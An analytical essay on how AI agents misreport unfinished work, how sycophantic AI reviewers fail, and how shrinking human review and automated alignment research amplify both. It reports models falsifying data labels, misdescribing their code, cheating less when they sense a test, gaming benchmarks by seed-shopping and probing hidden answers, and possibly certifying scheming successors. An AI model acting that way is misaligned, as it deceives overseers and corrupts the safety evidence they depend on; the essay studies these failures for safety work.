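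Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found an even larger improvement but was less confident in it. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days to test and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

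Anthropic's models show a similar trend. Cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for signs that a model is treating an audit as a test. The share of transcripts in which this awareness seems to have influenced something the model did rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the other scores.

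One small experiment suggests that the adjustment could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a model that cheats a fifth as often when told it is being tested will look much more honest in a system card than it is at work. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 could produce this pattern.

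The rest of that experiment is more relevant to false reports. On a larger set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. When the automated grader flagged Fable for cheating, peralice skimmed its explanations and at first concluded that the grader had bugs. Fable had actually misdescribed its solutions, stating slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the real change is that it takes bait that looks like a test less often.

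Even if the models are more honest on a fixed set of tasks, people attempt harder projects as models improve, so the share of unfinished jobs may not fall. METR (2026), which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have done.

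Greenblatt noticed something like this between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The older model often stopped early and claimed to be finished as it neared the limit of its 200,000-token context window (tokens are word fragments). The newer one had a window of a million tokens and tended to do the same after roughly 500,000 to 700,000. This later onset made it much more useful, but users who then assigned it longer jobs would have met the same problem. OverclaimBench gives another reason for caution, since it found that capability had no effect within the Claude and GPT families on how honestly a model reported an unfinished review.

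Agents are also doing more work. Fable 5.2 is up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and costs less, so users can run more agents on more tasks. Even if agents misreport a smaller share of their unfinished jobs, the number of false reports can still rise as they take on more jobs.

Suppose a company gives its agents 10,000 jobs, and they leave 10% unfinished and misreport 40% of those. That makes 400 false reports. A new model misreports only 10% of its unfinished jobs, a fourfold improvement. But the company now assigns 30,000 harder jobs, of which 30% remain unfinished, so it receives 900 false reports. Much smaller changes would cancel the 30% drop in mild flags. If the work stayed equally difficult, a 43% increase in the number of jobs would be enough.

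The same arithmetic applies to sycophantic verdicts, except that if the verdicts become training data, a lower rate of sycophancy in newer models doesn't remove the sycophantic verdicts that earlier models already added to that data.

### Greenblatt's forecast

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behavior he described, including overselling and unflagged cheating, would be greatly reduced or at least no longer be among the top few obstacles to the models' usefulness. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated by then.

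The forecast is about tasks that are as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones, are as hard to check, require as much autonomy relative to the model's abilities, and are as far from what developers mainly train for. A new model's better score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence for the forecast. He expected new models to stop early without good reason much less often, but was pretty uncertain whether they would still oversell their work.

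With several months left, the first half of the forecast looks likely to come true. The drops in OpenAI's coding and search tests are large, and the wording is easy to satisfy, because the behavior could stop being a main obstacle to usefulness without becoming rare. Virtual elimination looks much less likely. In OverclaimBench, even the most honest model misreported over half of its incomplete reviews, and a short script could have counted the files the model had opened. Newer models may do better, but if peralice's impression is right, Fable 5.2 hasn't made much progress on overclaiming.

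Greenblatt thought similar misalignment would very likely persist on the fuzziest tasks, where checking the work may be nearly as hard as doing it. He reasoned that developers have strong commercial reasons to fix problems that customers notice and can measure, but he was somewhat skeptical that those incentives would fix the rest.

The published figures can't settle this part of the forecast because nearly all of them come from tasks with a known answer or a log to check against. An exercise in the newest Claude system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), gives a hint. Teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on problems involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, but no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle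 yet pervasive failures of judgment", including a tendency to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

This could easily be a lack of skill rather than dishonesty, since the tasks were very hard. But a model that overrates the novelty of an idea makes the same kind of mistake as the reviewer that calls a 0.4-point gain encouraging, and neither mistake would show up in a log of actions.

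## How does each failure grow as humans review a smaller share of the work?

A person who checks an AI reviewer's verdicts can correct the lenient ones and catch false reports the reviewer missed. There is fairly good evidence that people now check a smaller share of AI-written code, though usually more than the example team's 5%. Simple arithmetic suggests that the first large cut in human review causes most of the harm. After that, the number of undetected false reports depends mainly on how much work the agents do, while the growth of sycophancy depends on whether companies train new models on old models' verdicts.

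### Evidence that people are checking less

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer merged. The developers met the goal ten months later, by which time the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

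Human reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human review also became shallower. The share of pull requests on which human reviewers wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share they approved without commenting stayed at about 50%.

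Because the volume tripled, these percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code. If the company used to produce 1,000 pull requests a month, about 110 had no human review. At 3,100 a month and a review share of 68%, about 990 have none, nine times as many. People were reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before, so a manager who looked only at the reviewers' output would have seen them working harder.

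He and colleagues found no harm from this. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, so the researchers treat them only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reviewers don't seem to have been especially careless with AI-authored code. It was about as likely to get a human review as similar-sized changes by the same developer in the same month, and it drew about 9% more comments. The problem was more that there was too much code of every kind. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so review may be declining more slowly elsewhere.

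Open-source AI projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. It counts a pull request as reviewed if someone other than the author formally reviewed it. Among developers it calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The typical gap in review rate between pull requests with and without traceable AI use was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people produced most of it. Only 17% of pull requests had traceable AI use by the end, so the comparison group may include many with hidden AI use.

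Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI research but that humans remain involved. About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). That figure measures human steering and contribution, not the share of changes that humans review. Someone can tell an agent what to build and never read the result, and a reviewer may still have carefully checked a change that needed no steering.

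The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* is more relevant, because in it Google says that its developers review AI-generated code. This is evidence against the idea that companies everywhere are giving up on human review. But it doesn't show how closely the developers read the code, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

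Longer tasks can also reduce the share of work that humans review, even if a person looks at every finished job. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate models' time horizons, meaning the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's mostly software tasks, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. Someone who checks only finished work would therefore have gone from one check per hour of skilled work to one per 27 hours.

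The 27-hour figure is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler re-analysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applies here, the real figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The trend was much more stable, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

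A time horizon also measures what models can do, not how people supervise them. Companies could give models longer tasks and add more checkpoints, and they may have to for fuzzy work, where the models are weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

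### How many false reports get through

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose agents write N reports, and a share p of them are false. An AI reviewer reads every report and catches a share d of the false ones. People then check a random share q of the reports and catch a share h of the false ones they see. The number that nobody catches is:

undetected = N · p · (1 − d) · (1 − q·h)

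If N is 10,000 and p is 5%, there are 500 false reports. If d is 50%, the AI reviewer misses 250 of them. If people check everything and h is 90%, only 25 get through. If they check 10%, about 228 get through, and if they check 1%, about 248 do. Cutting human review from 100% to 10% therefore multiplies the undetected false reports by about nine, but cutting it from 10% to 1% adds only about 20. Stopping human review would add about two more.

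Below 10%, then, the number of reports matters much more than the review share. This is clearer if people can check only a fixed number of reports, R. Since q = R/N, the formula becomes:

undetected = p · (1 − d) · (N − h·R)

With R at 1,000, people catch at most 22.5 false reports on average, however many reports the agents write. That leaves 2.5 false reports undetected at a volume of 1,000 reports, about 228 at 10,000, and about 2,478 at 100,000. The first tenfold increase in volume multiplies the undetected false reports by 91 because it exceeds the reviewers' capacity. The second multiplies them by about 11, which is close to the growth in volume.

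A false share of 5% is not extreme. About 6% of all runs in Advani's customer-service benchmark ended in a false success, and the rates for long research write-ups were far higher. The counts are proportional to the false share p, so they would be four times as high at 20%. The catch rate d is harder to choose because the formula ignores false alarms. A reviewer that rejects every report has a d of 100% but is useless, and o3 came fairly close to rejecting every report when its only job was to look for fabrication.

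### Chains of dependent work

The count treats all false reports as equally important, but one that later work depends on can do much more damage. Suppose a project has 20 stages, each of which relies on the report from the stage before. If a share s of the reports are false and undetected, the chance that the final result rests on at least one of them is:

P = 1 − (1 − s)²⁰

Without a reviewer, s is 5%, and 64% of final results rest on at least one false report. If a reviewer catches half of the false reports at each stage, s is 2.5% and the figure falls to 40%. If humans also check 10% of the reports at each stage, it falls only to 37%, while checking every report would reduce it to about 5%.

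Longer chains quickly cancel the reviewer's benefit. With 40 stages and the same reviewer, the figure is back to 64%. If the number of dependent stages grew in proportion to METR's time horizons, which Kinniment and colleagues estimate are doubling about every 3.6 months, a company would lose that benefit in less than four months. That assumption is doubtful, because an agent with a longer horizon may do in one stage what used to take several.

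A conclusion that rests on a false report can still be correct. If a worker claims five seeds but ran only two, the other three might well have given the same result. If only a fifth of false reports would change the conclusion, the 64% falls to 18% and the 40% to about 10%. Later work also exposes some false reports. An agent that receives a program its colleague never finished will probably notice when it tries to run it, but nothing similar would alert an agent that receives an average over seeds that were never run.

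The calculation also assumes that false reports are spread evenly across projects, but they probably cluster in the hardest ones. Suppose the rate is 1% per stage in half of the projects and 9% in the other half, which is still 5% on average. Without a reviewer, about 18% of the easy projects and 85% of the hard ones would rest on a false report. That is 52% overall, compared with 64% if the rate were 5% in every project. Clustering therefore reduces the total number of affected projects but increases the number of hard ones affected, and those are where people most need to trust the reports.

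### Training on slanted verdicts

Sycophancy could grow even if the amount of work stayed the same, because a company can train its next model on the current reviewer's verdicts. Suppose the reviewer endorses an unjustified hope in 20% of the cases where it knows what the lead wants. That is one endorsement for every four honest verdicts, or odds of 0.25. If each round of training doubles the odds, the share of endorsements rises to 33% after one round, 50% after two and 67% after three.

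Under the earlier single-round formula with β at 0.1, a slight bias is enough to double the odds: raters need to choose the agreeable verdict only about 52% of the time. The assumption that this bias carries over from one round to the next at the same strength is more questionable.

If each new model starts from a fresh base model and learns from fresh human ratings, the push doesn't accumulate and the share stays at 33%. If the push carries over but halves every round, the share goes from 33% to 41% to 46% and never passes 50%. The push could also get stronger, since a more sycophantic model is also a more sycophantic judge. If the odds double in the first round, triple in the second and quadruple in the third, the share reaches 86%.

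Each of these experiments covers only a single round or training run, so we can't tell from them which pattern is realistic. They do suggest that doubling may be too fast. The value-based rubrics in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment raised the odds of inappropriate agreement by only about 9% compared with a neutral judge. At that rate, the odds would take roughly eight rounds to double. But a company might train much longer and harder on its reviewer's scores.

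Human review can slow this growth if people's verdicts also go into the training data. Suppose that human verdicts are unbiased and make up a share q of the data, and that training on a mixture has a proportional effect on the log odds. Each round then multiplies the odds by 2^(1−q). After three rounds, the share of endorsements is still 20% if people provide all the verdicts, but it is 41% if they provide half, 62% if they provide a tenth and 66% if they provide a hundredth. As with false reports, most of the increase has occurred by the time the review share falls to 10%.

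People who catch 90% of false reports are useful whatever their opinions, but those who like agreement, as many Chatbot Arena voters did, can make the training data worse. Adding more ratings of that kind would increase the bias.

### What 400 audits can find

A small number of human checks can still reveal how biased a reviewer is. Suppose auditors independently score a random sample of the write-ups that the reviewer has scored. For each write-up, we subtract the auditor's score from the reviewer's, then take the average of these differences. If we measure the bias in standard deviations of the differences, the uncertainty in the average is:

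standard error = 1/√n

where n is the number of audits. With 400 audits, the standard error is 0.05, so a bias of 0.1 standard deviations is twice as large as the standard error, which is about the usual threshold for statistical significance. To give a sense of scale, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in a reviewer's scores would raise its approval rate from 50% to about 54%, if the scores follow a bell curve.

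The number of audits needed doesn't depend on the total number of write-ups. The same 400 audits work for 10,000 write-ups, a review share of 4%, and for a million, a share of 0.04%. But 400 is close to a minimum, because chance will push the measured bias below the threshold about half the time. A company that wanted an 80% chance of detecting the bias would need about 785 audits. Halving the bias would quadruple the number required.

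This is harder on fuzzy tasks, because experts disagree more about them and the differences between reviewer and auditor vary more. If the standard deviation of those differences doubles, the same bias in points is 0.05 standard deviations, and the number of audits needed rises from 400 to 1,600.

The audits also measure only the difference between the reviewer's bias and the auditors' own. If both lean towards the lead's preferred result by 0.1 standard deviations, the average difference is zero and no number of audits will reveal the bias. If the auditors lean by only 0.08, the visible difference is 0.02. Detecting that would take about 10,000 audits, and the company would then believe the bias was a fifth of its real size. In the example team, the lead would be a poor auditor for this purpose because she hopes the filter works.

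A random sample can measure the rate of false reports too. In the earlier illustration, if the AI reviewer approves all the honest reports, it passes 9,750 reports, of which 250 are false. A sample of 400 would contain about 10 false ones, and the auditors would find about 9. The company would then have a fair estimate of the rate, but about 241 false reports would remain unidentified.

A known bias in scores is easier to correct, because the company can subtract it from every score. This works only if the bias is roughly uniform, and the bias from sycophancy probably isn't. Suppose the reviewer is lenient by one standard deviation on the tenth of projects where it knows what the lead wants, and unbiased on the rest. The average bias is 0.1 standard deviations, but subtracting that from every score would leave most of the leniency in place and lower the other projects' scores for no reason.

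### A lenient reviewer lets more false reports through

The two failures also interact, because a sycophantic reviewer catches fewer false reports. If the catch rate d falls from 50% to 20%, the reviewer misses 80% of false reports instead of 50%, so 1.6 times as many get through.

Three rounds of the training described above could lower d from 50% to about 21%. Suppose the reviewer catches 62.5% of false reports when it judges honestly and none when it goes along with what the lead wants. Then d is 50% if the reviewer goes along 20% of the time, and about 21% if it goes along 67% of the time. This assumes that every false report supports the result the lead wants, which is too pessimistic, though an agent that invents a result has an obvious reason to invent a welcome one.

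The table shows the number of undetected false reports per 10,000 and the share of 20-stage projects that rely on at least one such report. Both figures apply when people check the same share of reports at every stage.

| Human review share | Undetected, d = 50% | Undetected, d = 20% | Projects affected, d = 50% | Projects affected, d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 40 | 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 228 | 364 | 37% | 52% |
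| 1% | 248 | 396 | 39% | 55% |

A lenient reviewer makes the number of false reports 1.6 times as high in every row, which adds 15 with full human review but about 136 with 10% review. Sycophancy in the reviewer therefore does much more harm when few people are checking. At 10% review, making the reviewer lenient does more damage than removing all the human checkers, which would add only about 22 false reports.

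If the workers are rewarded in training for the reviewer's approval, they may also write more false reports, because a more lenient reviewer approves more of them. If p rose from 5% to 10% as a result, the 364 would become 728. This effect could easily matter more than the factor of 1.6, but there is no good estimate of how strong it is.

### Testing the other assumptions

The formula assumes that the AI reviewer and the human checker are independent, meaning that people are as likely to catch a false report the reviewer missed as one it caught. This is probably too optimistic, since some false reports are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose half of the 500 false reports are crude and half are subtle. The reviewer catches 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones, while people catch 99% and 81%. The averages are still 50% and 90%, but with full human review, 43 false reports get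 through instead of 25. When people review only 10% of the work, 229 get through instead of 228. The assumption therefore matters a lot under full review but has little effect when people check a small share.

Correlation between reviewers' errors matters more for panels of AI reviewers, because every reviewer reads every report. If two reviewers each miss half of the 500 false reports, a company that assumed their errors were independent would expect 125 to get past both. With the average error correlation that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured, about 174 would.

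Audits may not be random either. People often check the reports that look suspicious, which is sensible if their suspicions are accurate. If they review 10% of reports and match the 72% hit rate of Advani's word-based classifier, about 88 of the 250 false reports would get through, compared with 228 under random selection. At the best AI judge's hit rate of 13%, about 221 would get through, barely fewer than under random selection.

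A sample of reports chosen because they look suspicious doesn't represent the rest, so the company can't use it to estimate the reviewer's average bias without a correction. And if the company lets an AI reviewer decide which reports need a person, no person will see the reports that fool the reviewer. This arrangement is plausible, since the company that He and colleagues studied began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval late in the study.

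The least realistic assumption may be that people stay equally careful as their workload grows. At that company, the typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing to mention. But suppose, for illustration, that a commented review catches 90% of false claims and a silent approval catches 30%. With the shares that He and colleagues measured, human review would have caught about 50% of false claims before the change and 33% after it. Assuming a 90% catch rate for every human review would have produced estimates of 80% and 61%.

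## Which failure is more dangerous in automated alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and a leading proposal is to have AI agents do more and more of it. Mistakes in this research can be unusually harmful because a company may rely on the results when deciding whether its next model is safe to deploy. Sycophancy is probably the more dangerous failure here, since that decision depends on how people and agents interpret the evidence, and people can't confirm an interpretation by checking logs. But false reports can also do serious damage, and some of the worst errors can happen without any dishonesty.

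### Using each model to check the next

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, describe one version of the plan in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. A developer starts with agents that it has good reason to believe aren't scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. These agents research how to align the next model and gather evidence about whether it is scheming. If the evidence that it isn't scheming is good enough, the developer deploys that model, which then helps to study its successor. At first, humans choose the research directions and weigh the evidence. Later, they act more like a funding body that reads what its grantees have produced.

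Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. The estimate needs to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If developers give each of 100 models a 99% chance of being safe, about 99 of them should be safe.

Some tasks in alignment research are crisp, such as writing the code for an experiment, but deciding what the experiment implies is fuzzy. Fuzzy tasks aren't always hard to supervise. People can reliably tell whether a photo contains a bus, even if they would struggle to write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and they highlight two in alignment research.

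One task is deciding what a test measures. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster, so researchers rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. They then have to judge how much these reveal about the situation they care about. The other task is combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw.

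Scientists in other fields also misjudge evidence, but later work usually corrects them. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and then the theory of relativity persuaded them otherwise. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, the correction may come only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

### How evidence can mislead without scheming

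If a developer trains its research agents on human ratings of their work, training removes the mistakes that raters notice and leaves the ones they don't. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure and expect it to concentrate errors where reviewers are least likely to find them.

For example, suppose an agent's research contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 50 errors and miss 50. If training then removes the same proportion of each kind, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain, of which the reviewers find 9 and miss 41. The research now contains half as many errors, and the number reviewers miss has fallen by only 18%. But the number they find has fallen by 82%, so they will probably think the research has improved far more than it has.

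An assessment can also go wrong when every study behind it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how agents behave. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose the chance of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers, which is odds of 0.25. Each paper reports a reassuring result, which is half as likely if the model is scheming. If the papers are independent, they divide the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024:

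odds of scheming = 0.25 / 1,024 ≈ 0.00024

That is a probability of about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would produce reassuring results as often as any other:

odds of scheming = 0.25 × (0.9/1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 0.025

The probability is now about 1 in 41, roughly a hundred times higher. More papers of the same kind would hardly lower it, because even a thousand couldn't bring it below about 2.4%.

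The same numbers give a rough sense of the harm false reports could do. If the theory is sound but the agents invented five of the ten studies, the other five still reduce the probability to about 0.8%. In this example, inventing half the evidence does less damage than a shared flaw that nobody accounted for. But this probably understates the harm, because it treats the invented studies as merely missing. If agents mostly invent results when the real ones would be bad news, the true risk is higher. An invented test of the theory itself could also be why nobody noticed the shared flaw.

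Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which could reveal the test to the model taking it. Agents will produce so much research that reviewers may rush, and the agents' arguments may eventually become too hard for any human to follow. Agents may also start to design the metrics that other agents optimise, and a flaw in one metric would then affect every study that uses it.

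This claim rests on argument, since the paper has no experiment comparing how often reviewers miss errors in AI research and in human research. Human scientists also write partly to please reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current models' work are still relatively easy to catch, but they cite some evidence that the problem gets worse as tasks get harder. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks.

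### Where the two failures enter

Optimisation pressure is the step that depends most on approval-seeking. It produces sycophancy in the broad sense, because the agent's work becomes better at earning high ratings than at being right, even if the agent doesn't intend to please anyone. Approval-seeking also makes errors more correlated, since agents that learn from the same reward model pick up the same biases. It could also distort the overall assessment directly if the agents combining the evidence know that the company hopes to release the model.

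A false report can make an individual study wrong, but the assessment can fail even if agents accurately report everything they did. Still, a false report could do a lot of harm at certain points. For example, if an agent falsely claims to have validated a new metric, every later study that optimises it will rely on an unvalidated metric.

Some of the steps can happen without sycophancy or fabrication. An agent trying its best to be accurate can still choose a revealing file name or rely on a mistaken theory.

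### Why safety research may suffer more

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that overselling harms safety research more than it harms capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. Capabilities researchers can often check a new method by running a benchmark, while safety research has weaker feedback and incentives. He thinks the difference is probably modest for now but expects it to grow as developers fix the problems that matter most commercially.

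If overselling makes a model less useful, a developer needs a more capable model to get the same amount of safety research done. Greenblatt points out that the chance of scheming, and the damage it could do, mostly depend on capability, so the developer would take on more risk for the same benefit.

His larger worry is about handing safety research over to AI systems. He expects that they will eventually have to take over nearly all of it, possibly very quickly, because humans won't be able to judge the results well. The hope is that the first systems to take over will be trustworthy enough to improve their successors, which will then do the same for theirs. But judging whether a successor is trustworthy is an open-ended task with no clear test, the kind of task on which he finds current models perform worst. If the first generation oversells its safety work, the next could start with flaws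 nobody knows about.

Commercial pressure might not prevent overselling in safety research. Developers could fix overselling in capabilities research by collecting better training data for those tasks, or by focusing on metrics that are easy to check. Greenblatt thinks neither would do much for the hardest safety research. Training methods that generalise broadly would help far more, and might mostly solve the problem if the models aren't scheming.

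Greenblatt also says that models barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks. That would hold back safety research even if the models were completely honest about the results.

Honest but wrong work may be the less visible danger. Greenblatt considers it fairly likely that by the time AI fully automates AI research, developers will be in a situation he calls "Slopolis". In fields where experts disagree, even very capable systems would produce poor work that looks good, and they might not know it was poor. Asking an agent directly, which usually worked for Greenblatt, wouldn't help in Slopolis, because the agent could sincerely answer that the work was excellent.

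### Would lazy systems be dangerous?

Some sceptics of extinction risk accept that training may produce deceitful, sycophantic and lazy AI systems, but think this makes the worst outcomes less likely. They argue that taking over the world would be extremely difficult, and a system that cuts corners has little reason to attempt it. Such a system would also be of little help to terrorists, since it might assure them that their weapon worked without having done the hard parts. Progress towards much more powerful systems would slow down too, because agents in fields without firm benchmarks would produce impressive-looking but worthless results instead of discoveries.

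This is a reasonable reply to anyone who sees an oversold write-up as the first step in a plan to seize power. It's less convincing about safety research, because the research agents in Bowkis and colleagues' scenario could do harm without any ambitions of their own, by certifying a successor that has some. Greenblatt also thinks apparent-success-seeking could become more ambitious if developers train models on longer, real-world tasks. A model might then learn to tamper with whatever people use to judge its work.

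The point about slower progress is stronger. If poor research held back capabilities as much as safety, the dangerous successor might arrive much later. But the length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling every few months, even though models often oversold their work. That fits Greenblatt's view that work with clear tests is less affected.

### Research that experiments can check

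The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he divides research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they can check whether a number went up. In sciences such as biology, they have to interpret their experiments, but they can test an interpretation with more experiments and have a good record of reaching agreement. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, so disagreements last much longer.

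Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is ordinary experimental science, and that people should be able to evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology. Agents could then do huge amounts of this work, including experiments on how to help people judge conceptual research. His first goal is fairly modest. He wants agents that match the best human experts and whose work humans can still evaluate.

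He does see a difference between an AI agent and a human colleague. People often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research and not just to please them. They have less such evidence about AI systems, so they need to be better at judging the work itself.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it first appears. He accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can do this for expert-level agents without much AI help. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about later stages, when agents increasingly put together the assessments themselves.

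Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers give some support to the optimistic view, at least for problems with a clear score. In the first, Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best achievable score − weak model's score)

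The best achievable score is the one the strong model gets after training on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a total cost of about $18,000.

The results were weaker elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but the second-best worsened coding results. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical write-up, the method tested had scored only 0.78. The production test therefore provides little evidence about the agents' best work.

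The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries.

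In the second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small models to reduce ten alignment failures, including sycophancy and deception. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method got about half an hour of training. Each benchmark score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0%, rather than the 53% an arithmetic mean would give.

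Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten failures. The leading methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Experienced human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human one on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The retrained models also got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers' check on general ability was too imprecise to rule out losses of that size.

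One part of the experiment came closer to the full plan. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released model, which had received all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. This is impressive, although the audit can only measure failures that someone already knew to look for.

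Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent retrained the same model hoping for a luckier score. In 10 it imitated the benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan, with some overlap. The researchers never reported a method that relied on cheating. But another copy of Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case, so it may have overlooked the same things as the agents it was judging.

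In both experiments, a separate system calculated the scores, so the agents had little opportunity to invent results. Most of the cheating instead produced real scores that meant less than they appeared to. Preventing fabrication is useful, but people still have to decide what a good score means. Humans also chose the problems and the benchmarks, which is much of the fuzzy work that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

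### When experts dispute the evidence

A recent disagreement shows how hard it can be to judge safety evidence, even when humans do most of the judging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. It combines eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, several of the claims could weaken at once, because estimates of capabilities and misalignment both draw on tests.

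Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

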